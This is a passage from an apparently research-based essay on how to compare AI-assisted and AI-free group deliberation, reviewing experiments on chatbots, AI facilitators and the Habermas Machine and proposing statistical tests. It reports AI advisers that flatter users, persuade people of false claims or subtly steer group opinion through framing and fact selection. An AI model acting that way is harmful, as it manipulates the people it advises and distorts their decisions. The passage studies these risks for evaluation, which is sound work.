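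A conclusion is also suspect if it ignores a fact that a member held and thought relevant, or one that the others say would have changed their minds. Other omissions don't count, because every discussion leaves out nearly everything its members know, and mostly rightly. Even honest and careful people can reach a conclusion that leaves out what several of them knew. *Public Disagreement* (Sethi and Yildiz, 2012) models people whose starting outlooks vary independently and aren't visible to others. When such a person expresses a strong opinion, listeners can't tell how much of it comes from evidence and how much from outlook, and some private information never comes out. In large groups, communication breaks down entirely.

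Counting one source several times is the clearest error in principle, as the five readers of one article showed. But the readers may also have checked the article for flaws. Suppose that if the article is sound its claim is true, and if it is flawed the claim is as likely to be true as false. A reader who is 67% sure of the claim must then think there is a one in three chance that the article is sound. If each reader checked it separately and would have caught a flaw half the time, then once they learn that the other four found no flaw either, the group should be about 94% sure. If each would have caught a flaw only a tenth of the time, the group should be only about 72% sure. So the other readers' agreement can still be evidence when they share a source, and its strength depends on how well they checked.

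Shared sources are also hard to see on moral questions. Five people may each feel that it would be wrong to have children on the ships, and their views may look independent even though they all come from growing up in the same culture. For the same reason, widespread comfort with slavery in a slaveholding society was weak evidence that slavery was acceptable. Members who privately consult the same AI system also share a source, which can be hard to notice because the system can word its advice differently for each of them.

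The most direct sign that a move to an extreme was a mistake is that the group withdraws its conclusion once it hears the arguments it was missing. But even a well-founded belief should give way to strong enough new evidence, so a reversal points to an earlier mistake only if those arguments were available at the time. The reversal can also be the mistake, if members gave in to a skilled advocate. A good check is whether the new position lasts after someone has answered the advocate and members have recorded their views privately.

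Refusing to withdraw a view is much less informative. Sunstein notes that people who hear an opposing view often become more attached to their own, particularly on questions of morality and fairness. The Quakers who opposed slavery had heard its defenders all their lives and didn't change their minds, but the members of a hate group may be just as steadfast. Telling them apart requires looking at the other signs, such as whether their beliefs come from a few sources that they repeat to one another, and which facts they refuse to discuss.

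## What happens when AI-assisted and AI-free groups are compared directly?

Most of the evidence so far comes from groups that had no AI, so claims about how AI-assisted groups would differ have been guesses. Researchers, many of them at Google DeepMind and Microsoft, have now run experiments comparing the two kinds of group directly. In the larger experiments, the AI systems were only asked to help members think before they met, chair the discussion, or draft a statement that everyone could accept. None was supposed to take a side on the question, so the results are better evidence about facilitation than about advice.

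### Talking with a chatbot before the group meets

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, the experiment in which a chatbot improved the quality of discussion, also measured changes in people's opinions. Haiwen Li and colleagues gave each participant a neutral summary of one American policy: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. Participants rated the policy from 1 to 7 and were then randomly assigned to spend seven minutes talking with the chatbot, writing answers to the same questions alone, or watching an unrelated video. Groups of three who had done the same activity then discussed the policy by text for ten minutes, without AI, and rated it again.

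The researchers wanted a supporter and an opponent in every group but couldn't find enough of both on two of the policies. They ended up with 303 two-sided groups and 88 one-sided ones. To measure extremity, they took each person's distance from the middle of the scale, which can be at most 3 points. In the one-sided groups it rose like this:

| Before the discussion, members | Rise in those seven minutes | Rise during the discussion | Total rise |
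|---|---|---|---|
| talked with the chatbot | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| wrote alone | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| watched a video | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

People in one-sided groups became more extreme in every arm. Their average distance from the middle of the scale rose from about 2.1 before the discussion to 2.4 after it, a third of the distance that remained to the end of the scale. In two-sided groups it rose by 0.04, which could be due to chance.

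Unlike the Colorado experiment, this study included mixed groups as well as like-minded ones, and only the like-minded groups became more extreme. But the researchers didn't assign people to like-minded groups at random. More than half of the groups discussing public broadcasting were like-minded, compared with about a sixth of those discussing facial recognition, so the comparison is partly between topics. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for topic and starting position.

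The chatbot groups polarized less during the discussion than the video groups (0.24 against 0.36), but a difference this size could easily be chance (p = 0.30). Most of it also disappears if you count the seven minutes beforehand, when the chatbot's users had already become slightly more extreme. AI-assisted and AI-free groups of like-minded people would both have polarized here, and the gap between them would have been close to zero.

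Brauer's finding that people harden their views by restating them suggested that a chatbot that interviews people might have the same effect. This experiment partly tests that idea. Across all groups, people who had written alone were 0.13 points more extreme before the discussion than people who had watched the video, a difference that was barely statistically significant. People who had talked with the chatbot were 0.06 points more extreme than the video group, a difference that was not significant. So if being interviewed by a chatbot does harden views, the effect here was weak, and the discussion then erased the differences.

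### Did the chatbot steer anyone?

Over the whole experiment, people who used the chatbot moved by an average of 0.73 points in either direction, compared with 0.76 for those who wrote alone and 0.79 for those who watched the video. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot didn't systematically steer people, but that inference is weaker than it looks.

Failing to detect a difference doesn't establish that there is none. The researchers report that no pair of these totals differed with a p-value below 0.43. For the chatbot and the video, which differ by 0.06 points, that implies a standard error of at least 0.076, and so a 95% range at least as wide as −0.21 to +0.09. Compared with the video, the chatbot could have cut total movement by a quarter or raised it by a tenth. This fairly narrow range counts against a large effect. But to claim that two arms are equal, researchers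 normally decide beforehand the largest difference they would ignore, then check that the whole range falls within that limit. With a limit of 0.1 points, this comparison would fail.

The bigger problem is that the amount of movement is the wrong thing to measure, because it ignores direction. Suppose two groups of three people all start at 4. One group's members all move to 5 after the video, and the other's all move to 3 after talking with the chatbot. Both groups have moved the same amount, but their conclusions are two points apart.

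Li and colleagues' results on the direction of opinion change are better evidence for their view. Participants moved about a third of a point against facial recognition and against work requirements, and hardly at all on broadcasting, with no detectable difference in direction between arms. But steering that pushes people in opposite directions may not show up in an average.

Chatbot users changed their ratings by 0.42 points before the discussion, compared with 0.30 for the writing group and 0.24 for the video group. During the discussion they changed them by 0.55 points, compared with 0.70 for the video group. The researchers suspect that the chatbot let people work through considerations early that the other groups met only in the discussion. But perhaps the chatbot led people to ratings they wouldn't otherwise have given, and talking with peers partly reversed the change. The total change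 could be the same in either case. If the second explanation is right, people who used the chatbot but never joined a discussion would have ended up with different ratings.

A chatbot can also influence a group without changing anyone's rating. One participant who strongly opposed facial recognition was told by the chatbot that a supporter might see quick identification of suspects as a necessary trade-off for safety. The participant's rating stayed at 1, but in the discussion they told the others that the technology could help catch criminals and find missing people. A similar participant who had written alone brought up only the abuses. The group with the chatbot user heard more of the relevant considerations, which looks like an improvement, but the additional ones depended on what the chatbot raised.

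The chatbot also had unusually strict instructions not to persuade, praise or criticise, and to keep its replies to two or three sentences. The researchers say that their results don't carry over to ordinary commercial chatbots, and that even a carefully neutral system could steer people subtly. So the experiment is a reasonable test of the safest kind of assistance, and it detected no problems, though it could have missed small ones.

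### More facts on the table, no better decisions

Nobody knows the right answer to public policy questions, so these results can't show whether either kind of group did well. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, used a hidden profile, a task in which the researchers know the right answer. They had 281 groups of five choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Across all 30 facts about the cities, with each good one counted as +1 and each bad one as −1, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But each member saw only some of the facts, and in each selection Myloria came first with 3 and Eldoron scored 1 or 2.

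The groups had ten minutes to discuss the cities by text. The researchers randomly assigned each group to one of four conditions: no facilitator, a single message urging everyone to share what they knew, a human facilitator, or an AI facilitator running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The human facilitators were ordinary participants. Neither kind of facilitator had any facts about the cities, and both had instructions to make sure everyone contributed and to keep a tally of pros and cons.

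| | No facilitator | One message | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts mentioned, compared with no facilitator | | +1.3 | +0.4 | +2.9 |
| Groups in which every member added a fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Groups whose mentioned facts favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Groups that chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

The AI facilitated better than the amateurs did. It sent fewer messages, but it addressed 68% of them to a particular member, often one who had said little, compared with 25% for the amateurs. Groups with the AI mentioned more facts than groups in any other arm, without sending more messages. Addressing quiet members directly would be a sensible remedy for a group that overlooks what they know.

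The AI didn't help the groups choose. The differences in the bottom row could be due to chance (p = 0.42). With about 70 groups in each arm, the shares imply that the AI's effect on the chance of choosing Eldoron could lie anywhere between a fall of 23 percentage points and a rise of 7, so the experiment rules out a big improvement but not some harm.

The third row of the table shows where things went wrong. In 63% of the AI-facilitated groups, members mentioned enough facts to make Eldoron the best choice, yet only 23% of the groups chose it. The drop was smaller in groups without a facilitator, from 60% to 31%. The AI mainly helped members mention facts, and the experiments on discounting suggested that giving those facts proper weight is a separate step. Alsobay and colleagues estimated that each additional point in Eldoron's favour raised its odds against Myloria by about half, while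 each additional point in Myloria's favour cut them by about half, a proportionally larger effect. Members seem to have stuck with the city they preferred when they arrived.

These are associations, and the researchers warn against reading them as causes. If they held for groups that mentioned all 30 facts, those groups would choose Eldoron only about two-thirds of the time. Most groups mentioned far fewer facts, so this is a large extrapolation, but it suggests that many groups would choose the wrong city even with a perfect facilitator of this kind.

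Participants in all four arms rated their own performance highly, although more than two-thirds of the groups had failed to choose the best city. A high rating was therefore not a reliable sign that a group had chosen well.

Suppose a researcher who doesn't know the right answer compares one AI-free group with one AI-facilitated group, both picked at random. Both groups will have chosen Eldoron in 7% of such pairs, only one will have chosen it in 40%, and both will have rejected it in 53%. So when the two groups agree about Eldoron, both are wrong almost nine times in ten. In those cases, a researcher who treated the AI-free group as the standard might be right to conclude that the AI had done no harm, but would be wrong to conclude that the groups' decision was sound.

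In the farm-test example, agreement between two large groups was reassuring because each had its own separate evidence. Here the researchers gave every group the same misleading selection of facts, so the groups tended to make the same mistake. Real groups that rely on the same briefing, or grew up with the same assumptions, may also tend to share mistakes.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might keep a more persuasive tally. But a facilitator that pressed a group harder to accept its tally would come closer to giving advice.

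### A machine that drafts common ground

The most cited comparison involves the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements for a group to endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Groups usually had five members, who wrote their opinions and criticisms in private and never talked to one another. One question took about 15 minutes.

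The researchers first compared the machine with human mediators. After some training, one member of each of 75 six-person groups wrote a group statement, with the promise of a bonus if the others preferred it. The others preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Outside readers also found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. These are judgements about writing, though, and people can like a statement that is wrong. The system doesn't check facts, and the researchers say ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement.

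The researchers also measured agreement, defined as the difference between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Groups scored about 8 points higher after using the machine than before. In the first set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. In another 75 groups, members read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement didn't change. The difference in change between the two conditions was statistically significant.

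But those 75 groups weren't quite an example of AI-free deliberation, because their members didn't discuss anything. They were also recruited separately. The comparison therefore shows that the machine did more than expose people to one another's views, but not how it would compare with an ordinary conversation. Opinions also converged in the rounds where members preferred the human mediator's statement to the machine's, so much of the effect may come from having a mediator of any kind.

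The AI-assisted groups also showed something like group polarization. On average, members moved towards the initial majority. The majority grew in about 30% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. This resembles Lamm's example of the dissenter who moves towards everyone else, even though these members never met and wrote everything in private.

Members moved towards the majority even though the drafts didn't favour it. Minorities made up 29% of the members on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36, slightly more than their share. Perhaps people give up a position more willingly once they can see that the group has taken it seriously, or perhaps the majority had the better arguments. The researchers calculated the weights by placing each text on a line between agreeing and disagreeing, so the weights don't show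 which reasons a statement included.

The weight is also adjustable in such systems. Tessler and colleagues point out in their later paper that designers could amplify minority voices on purpose by changing the rule for counting the simulated votes. Whoever sets that rule has some influence over every group that uses the system.

In a virtual citizens' assembly, 200 people representative of the UK population used the machine in small groups to discuss nine questions over three weekly sessions. On five of the questions, opinion shifted in the same direction across the groups, which is the finding most relevant to steering.

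| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence that opinion shifted is strong for prisons and asylum and marginal for the other three issues. On Brexit, opinion didn't move. Tessler and colleagues see the shifts as a sign that free deliberation leads different groups to a common view, much as the philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued it would. That may be right, since a good argument should persuade people in whichever group they hear it.

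A slight bias in the machine would produce the same pattern, because every group used the same machine. Ordinary group polarization could also explain the results on prisons, the minimum wage and net zero, where most people agreed from the start. It fits asylum and national pride less well, since fewer than half agreed beforehand, although some of the rest may have been neutral. The assembly had no groups that discussed the same nine questions without the machine, so the table cannot separate the three explanations.

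The researchers tested for bias by checking whether groups moved further towards agreement when more of the machine's statements fell on the agreeing side of the group's own opinions. The estimated link was positive but not statistically significant (0.11, with a standard error of 0.07), so the data are consistent with no link and also with one twice as strong as the estimate. The test could also miss a bias shared by all groups. If the machine had tilted every group's statements on prisons by the same amount, there would have been little variation in tilt to correlate with how far the groups moved. A more direct test would be to check whether the statements on each question leaned to one side on average.

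### Smaller trials

In an earlier trial, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023, *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an AI assistant that suggested how to word their messages. The other person then rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views. These were conversations between individuals rather than a group reaching a conclusion, but the assistance changed how people treated each other, apparently without changing their positions on the policy.

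Another recent trial appears to favour AI more strongly but deserves much less weight. Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, placed participants on a grid of 25 positions and asked them whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. Each participant saw statements from neighbouring positions, chose the one they thought the group would most likely agree with and rewrote it for the next person. After eight rounds, the researchers measured how widely the statements varied, on a scale where 0 means they all took the same side. The all-human network scored 0.45, and a half-human, half-AI network (using xAI's Grok) scored 0.20.

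Gaubert and colleagues ran each of these networks once. They ran the all-AI network 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and the effect size they report for the difference between the two sets implies that individual runs varied by about 0.3. If human networks vary as much, a difference of 0.25 between two single runs would not be unusual. They call their results preliminary and say that repeated runs are needed.

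A low score isn't obviously good, either. In the mixed network, statements that denied the link between red meat and disease disappeared. The network may have settled a question or lost a minority view, depending on how strong the evidence for the link is, which the score doesn't measure.

### What can go wrong on the assisted side

None of these trials included an AI that tried to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues, in the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

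Language models can persuade people of both true and false claims. Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and in 2026 that language models can also effectively convince people to believe them. So if a group changes its mind after talking to an AI, the change by itself is weak evidence about who was right.

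Group discussion could either limit this kind of influence or spread it. If the AI has persuaded only one member, the others can challenge her. If it has privately persuaded all of them, each will find that the others seem to have reached the same view independently. The chatbot experiment came closest to the second case, since every member of an assisted group had talked to the same system. But that system was instructed not to persuade, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a persuasive system would do. Tessler and colleagues say that one-to-one coaching in particular needs careful monitoring, because an AI that builds rapport with people has more opportunity to manipulate them.

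An AI adviser can also do damage by telling people what they want to hear, a tendency AI researchers call sycophancy. Suppose such an adviser privately tells each member of a group how reasonable her view is, and each member moves a point further in the direction she already leaned. If all the members start at 5 on the seven-point scale, they end at 6, which looks just like group polarization. If three start at 3 and three at 5, they end at 2 and 6. The average is still 4, so a researcher who compares averages will find no gap, even though the two camps have moved from two points apart to four.

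Flattery is hard to detect by asking users, because people may well think an adviser who agrees with them is fair. Most users of the reflection chatbot said it had stayed neutral, and its instructions give some reason to believe them, but a flattering chatbot might have been rated the same way.

The Habermas Machine has a related weakness because it selects statements that it predicts members will approve of. Tessler and colleagues note that the component that predicts members' rankings and runs the simulated election contributed most to the groups' endorsement. The statements were still informative in small groups, but the researchers warn that optimising for endorsement in much larger groups could produce short, bland statements with little substance. Such statements might end a disagreement by leaving out the point in dispute.

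A final problem arises when many groups use the same model. Suppose that 11 AI-free groups each have an 80% chance of reaching the right answer, independently of one another. The chance that most of them are wrong is only about 1%. Now suppose that 11 assisted groups all adopt the verdict of a single adviser that is also right 80% of the time. Each assisted group is as reliable as each AI-free group, but there is a 20% chance that all of them are wrong. The assisted groups will always be unanimous, whereas the AI-free groups will all agree on the right answer only about 9% of the time. Anyone who took consensus as a sign of reliability would therefore trust the assisted groups more, even though the majority of the AI-free groups is more likely to be right.

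A larger trial doesn't remove an error of this kind. All 70 groups with an AI facilitator in the sporting event experiment used GPT-4o with one set of instructions. Adding more groups would give a more precise estimate of that facilitator's effect, including any quirk of its own, but wouldn't show whether another model had the same quirk.

Tessler and colleagues say that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who normally write in non-standard English or in other languages. An AI mediator with this flaw would misjudge the same kind of member in every group, so the groups' statements would all lean away from those members' views. Human mediators misjudge people too, but different mediators are less likely to make the same mistakes.

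Shared errors can also affect the measurements. In the reflection experiment, Google's Gemma was both the chatbot and the judge of discussion quality. If Gemma gives higher scores to arguments that sound like its own, people who had just spent seven minutes talking to it might score higher for picking up its style. Li and colleagues rescored every message with another Google model, and the results largely agreed, but two models from one company may have similar biases. They also had people rate a sample of 108 messages. On the 89 that both the people and Gemma rated as relevant, the overall scores correlated fairly well, at 0.70, but the scores for one of the seven components, respect for the groups that a policy affects, correlated at only 0.05.

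## How can a gap be traced to the adviser or to the AI-free group?

Polarization, a fact nobody mentioned, a slanted adviser and luck can all contribute to the same gap. A researcher can separate some of these causes with arithmetic and others only by running more groups. A group's final position is its starting position plus its shift, so subtracting the AI-free groups' average from the assisted groups' average gives

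gap = (assisted shift − AI-free shift) + difference at the start + chance.

The shifts in this formula are the averages we would see over a very large number of groups. Chance is the deviation from those averages in a real trial, which has only a few groups. A negative gap means that the assisted groups ended lower on the scale than the AI-free groups.

| Part of the gap | What feeds it |
|---|---|
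| AI-free shift | Facts and arguments that were new to some members, polarization, unmentioned facts, deference to early speakers, the briefing |
| Assisted shift | All of these, perhaps weaker or stronger than before, plus the adviser's facts, framing, flattery and persuasion, and members' trust in it |
| Difference at the start | Recruitment, and people dropping out |
| Chance | Who happened to be in each group, and who spoke first |

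Some causes affect both kinds of group equally. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, for example, groups with and without the chatbot both drifted against facial recognition and work requirements. If the researchers had only run groups with the chatbot, they might have blamed it for that drift. Subtracting one kind of group's result from the other's cancels the drift they share.

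Members' trust in an adviser can affect the assisted shift apart from what the adviser says. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises an objection that Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised to the Habermas Machine study. They argued that participants' trust in the system may come from misunderstanding its design, such as how it ranks statements. If so, a group could move more in response to a machine than to a person saying the same words, because it thinks the machine is objective.

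Random assignment keeps the initial difference between groups small, but a difference can reappear when people drop out. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), 34% of participants left between two sessions, and women and Republicans were more likely to leave. Comparing groups from separate studies is even riskier. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), a paper on AI facilitation, reports that participants in its second study expected less of AI facilitators from the outset. The researchers subtracted each person's expectations from their later ratings, but they caution that this doesn't make a comparison between studies randomized.

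Subtracting the starting difference doesn't always remove its effects either, because groups that start further from the middle tend to shift further. Suppose every group shifts by 60% of its initial lean. A group that starts 1 point from the middle ends at 1.6, and one that starts at 1.5 ends at 2.4. The difference between them has grown from 0.5 to 0.8, so subtracting the starting difference leaves 0.3 points that look like an effect of the adviser.

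### Groups that start on opposite sides

Polarization pushes a group further in the direction it already leaned, while a slanted adviser pushes every group the same way. Comparing groups that initially lean in opposite directions should therefore help to tell the two effects apart. None of the trials described so far used this design, so the method below is based on algebra and has not been tested in practice.

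Let *s* be +1 for a group that leans towards sending the settlement ships and −1 for a group that leans equally far against it. AI-free groups shift *p* points in the direction they already lean, so their shift is *p*·*s*. An adviser can change the amount of polarization, which multiplies this by some number *r*. It can also push the group *t* points in a fixed direction whatever its lean. The assisted shift is then *r*·*p*·*s* + *t*, and if the groups start level,

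gap = (*r*·*p*·*s* + *t*) − *p*·*s* = (*r* − 1)·*p*·*s* + *t*.

The gap is *t* + (*r* − 1)·*p* among groups that lean in favour and *t* − (*r* − 1)·*p* among groups that lean against. The average of these two gaps is *t*, the fixed push, and half their difference is (*r* − 1)·*p*, the change in polarization.

Here is an invented result on the seven-point scale:

| Starting lean | AI-free shift | Assisted shift | Gap |
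|---|---|---|---|
| For the ships | +0.6 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Against the ships | −0.6 | −0.2 | +0.4 |

The average gap is (−0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = +0.1, so the adviser pushed groups slightly towards the ships. Half the difference is (−0.2 − 0.4) / 2 = −0.3. Dividing this by *p*, which is 0.6, gives *r* − 1 = −0.5. So *r* is 0.5, which means the adviser also halved the polarization.

A researcher who had recruited only supporters of the ships would have seen a gap of −0.2 and might have concluded that the adviser was biased against the ships. One who had recruited only opponents would have seen a gap of +0.4, four times the actual push, and suspected a strong bias in favour. A researcher could also miss a push entirely: if *r* were still 0.5 but *t* were 0.3, the supporters' groups would show no gap, while the opponents' groups would show one of 0.6.

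Researchers can make each gap a fair comparison by randomly choosing which groups on each side get an adviser, even though they can't randomly assign which way people lean. They need to record the lean before anyone talks to the adviser. The reflection experiment would be hard to reanalyse this way, because most of its one-sided groups presumably leaned the same way on any given question.

Fixed pushes do seem to occur in practice. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three discussed how to divide a donation budget among three charities, with $7,200 of real money at stake across the project. In the larger of its two studies, 225 groups did this three times in random order, once with no facilitator, once with an AI that summarised the discussion, and once with an AI that looked for common failures, such as agreeing without giving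 reasons. Neither AI significantly changed how closely members agreed. But compared with having no facilitator, groups allocated 3.8 percentage points less to the Global Fund for Women with the summariser and 5.5 points less with the second AI.

Nine charities and two facilitators gave 18 comparisons in which a difference could have appeared by chance. The researchers report p < 0.001 for this charity, and the probability of a result that strong appearing by chance alone in at least one of 18 comparisons is less than 2%. They still call the analysis exploratory because they chose the sample size to detect changes in agreement.

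Parisi and colleagues suggest, based on the transcripts, that the facilitators gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating them. This could explain why charities on which people disagreed more saw larger shifts. But repeating unusual proposals moves the average only if most of them lie on the same side of it. Otherwise it makes groups differ more from one another without changing the average. So either the unusual proposals for the Global Fund for Women were mostly low, or something else also affected the average.

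### Where the test goes wrong

The algebra assumes that groups on the two sides polarize equally, and they often don't. In Myers and Bishop's study of race relations, the average shift was −1.91 for the prejudiced groups and only +0.47 for the others. If an adviser with no slant had halved both shifts, the gap would have been about +0.96 for the prejudiced groups and −0.24 for the others. Under the test, the average of +0.36 would count as a push towards less prejudice, although the adviser had only dampened the shifts on both sides.

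The AI-free groups' average shift can reveal this problem. If the two sides polarize equally, their shifts should be equal and opposite, and so average zero. Here they average −0.72. When the average is far from zero, *t* may just mean that the adviser weakened a drift the groups would have had anyway. The same thing happens if one side has no room to move, like the liberal groups in Boulder that started near the top of the scale.

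An adviser that pulls everyone to the middle causes a different problem, because it looks like a cure for polarization. Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left* reports a Financial Times analysis in which chatbots discussed 61 political topics with simulated users. On average, the chatbots moved hardliners on both sides away from extreme beliefs. In the mirror-image test, this gives a low *r* and a *t* near zero, the same result a researcher would hope to see from an adviser that corrects group errors. The pull is a correction if the reasons support the middle. But in the Quakers' discussions of slavery, such an adviser would have held back a group that was moving in the right direction. As Stanford Graduate School of Business notes in an article on slant in AI systems, a neutral stance can reinforce the status quo, which is itself a slant.

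Extreme cases are easier to detect. If the adviser moves supporters from 5 to 4.8 and opponents from 3 to 3.2, while the AI-free groups still shift by 0.6, *r* is about −0.33. A negative *r* means that the adviser not only prevented polarization but also left groups less extreme than they started. Explaining that requires reasons the groups hadn't considered.

An adviser that supplies true facts can also look as if it is steering the group. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a bot that added arguments nobody had made. The discussions covered more arguments as a result, even when participants knew that the bot was an AI. If most groups overlook the same strong argument against the ships, a bot that raised it would push both supporters and opponents towards staying. The test would then give a negative *t*, even though the groups had moved because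 they learned something.

The same number could come from an adviser that mentions only true facts that favour one side. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which AI-written summaries of historical events shifted readers' opinions even though the summaries were accurate. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), a press release about the research, emphasises that the chatbots weren't trying to persuade anyone. Someone therefore has to check what an adviser left out as well as whether its claims are accurate, and on moral questions people may disagree about which omissions matter.

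Flattering chatbots raise *r*. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people, in which short conversations with flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. The effect on attitudes came from a one-sided selection of facts, while the praise mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. Participants also saw the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, so their impressions would have misled a researcher.

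But a high *r* isn't proof of flattery, because an adviser that helped members pool separate evidence would also raise *r*. To tell which happened, researchers would have to look at what the members learned from the adviser.

It is hard to predict whether a given chatbot will reinforce a user's views or moderate them. *AI Pandering* found that chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations, and most strongly with extreme users. This appears to conflict with the Financial Times analysis, which found that chatbots drew extreme users towards the centre, even after allowing for flattery. The two studies may have measured different things, since a chatbot can concede a lot to an extreme user and still be more moderate than that user. Both studies used AI systems to simulate the users, so neither establishes what would happen in a group of people.

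### Further comparisons

Since *t* and *r* describe what an adviser did but not whether it was justified, researchers need other groups that isolate particular explanations. Suppose a trial of the settlement question had four kinds of group, all starting at the same average position:

| What the groups receive | Average shift towards leaving |
|---|---|
| Only the briefing (AI-free) | +0.2 |
| The adviser's facts and arguments on paper | +0.5 |
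| The same material from a human adviser | +0.6 |
| An AI adviser | +0.9 |

The AI-assisted groups end 0.7 points above the AI-free ones. The material by itself accounts for 0.3 of this gap, having a person present it adds 0.1, and the remaining 0.3 is specific to the AI. A researcher should look for steering first in this remainder, though it could also arise because the AI explains things more clearly.

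Parisi and colleagues had no human facilitators, partly because organisers rarely hire professionals for five-minute meetings and partly because human facilitators differ from one another, while an AI system can stay the same. These are reasonable grounds for a trial about workplace meetings. But a human chair might also repeat unusual proposals, so the trial can't show whether AI caused the shift away from the Global Fund for Women or whether any facilitator who summarises would have done so.

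Zhu and colleagues had a similar difficulty. They asked 527 Americans to argue for or against their own view on a political issue, either with a chatbot or by writing an essay alone. Among people who defended their own view, those who argued with the chatbot moved further towards the other side than those who wrote an essay. But arguing with the chatbot differed from writing an essay both in involving an AI and in being a back-and-forth conversation. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate the two and suggest that future studies include live conversations between people.

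Researchers can give an AI-free group a written copy of every fact and argument that an adviser gave to another group. In one trial reported by The Spokesman-Review, chatbots lost about half their persuasiveness when researchers told them not to use facts and evidence. The written information alone might therefore account for a good part of a gap. Some of the evidence those chatbots cited was inaccurate, though, and a written copy would repeat such errors.

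The paper copy also preserves the adviser's choice of what to include, so if groups with the copy move as far as groups with the adviser, that rules out an effect of the AI's conversational skill but not of its selection. A second paper version, written by people from both sides of the question, would help test the effect of selection. If the second version moves groups much less than the first, either the adviser's selection was slanted or the human writers missed something important, and a reader can compare the two documents to see which.

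If advisers built on three different models push groups in three directions, they can't all be following the reasons. Agreement between models is less informative, because they may share a slant. In the Financial Times analysis, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and China's DeepSeek all nudged users towards the centre-left by similar amounts, and only xAI's Grok nudged them towards the centre-right, so a trial that used only the first three would have found agreement.

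Parisi and colleagues compared three models in their smaller study and reported that groups with Gemini gave more to an animal welfare charity than groups without AI. The smaller study had no AI-free groups, so the baseline presumably comes from their larger study. If so, the difference could reflect who took part in each study.

When a question has a known answer, researchers can measure which groups came closer to it. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to work out a hidden rule with feedback from a chatbot. An ordinary chatbot's feedback made people more confident but less likely to find the rule, while people given unbiased examples found it five times as often. If the task had been a moral question, researchers could have mistaken the growing confidence for progress.

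The questions should be ones the adviser can't look up or recall, such as puzzles about fictional cities or predictions about events that haven't happened yet. Good results on them are encouraging but don't guarantee good advice on other questions, because an adviser could be excellent at forecasting and still be biased about whether people should settle other stars.

Researchers can instruct one adviser to favour a particular side and check whether their methods detect the bias. *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* (UW News, 2025) describes chatbots that researchers had deliberately biased, which often worked by changing how they framed a topic. If a trial can't detect a deliberate bias, its failure to find one in an ordinary adviser is weak evidence that there is none. Participants need a careful debriefing afterwards because the researchers misled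 them on purpose.

### How many groups a comparison needs

These comparisons are useless if variation between groups, like the differences among the worlds in Music Lab, hides the effects they are meant to detect. Suppose the groups' shifts have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so about two-thirds of groups fall within half a point of the average. With *n* groups of each kind, the standard error of the gap, which is the typical error due to chance, is 0.5 × √(2/*n*).

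| Groups of each kind | Standard error of the gap | Smallest true gap that a trial would usually detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| 25 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The last column gives the gap that would be statistically significant in about four trials out of five. With one group of each kind, the gap of one point in the first settlement example would be entirely unremarkable. (A researcher with only two groups also has no way to estimate the standard deviation, so the first row is generous.)

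The figure of 0.5 is assumed but probably realistic. The p-values that Li and colleagues report for their one-sided groups imply a standard deviation of about 0.45 for the change in extremity, if each arm had a similar number of these groups. Longer discussions could produce larger differences between groups, because members have more time to influence one another.

The relevant sample size is the number of groups rather than the number of people, as in the Colorado experiment. If each of ten six-person groups ends in complete agreement and an analyst treats the 60 people as separate observations, the standard error will look about 2.4 times smaller than it is, and chance differences will often look like an effect of the adviser.

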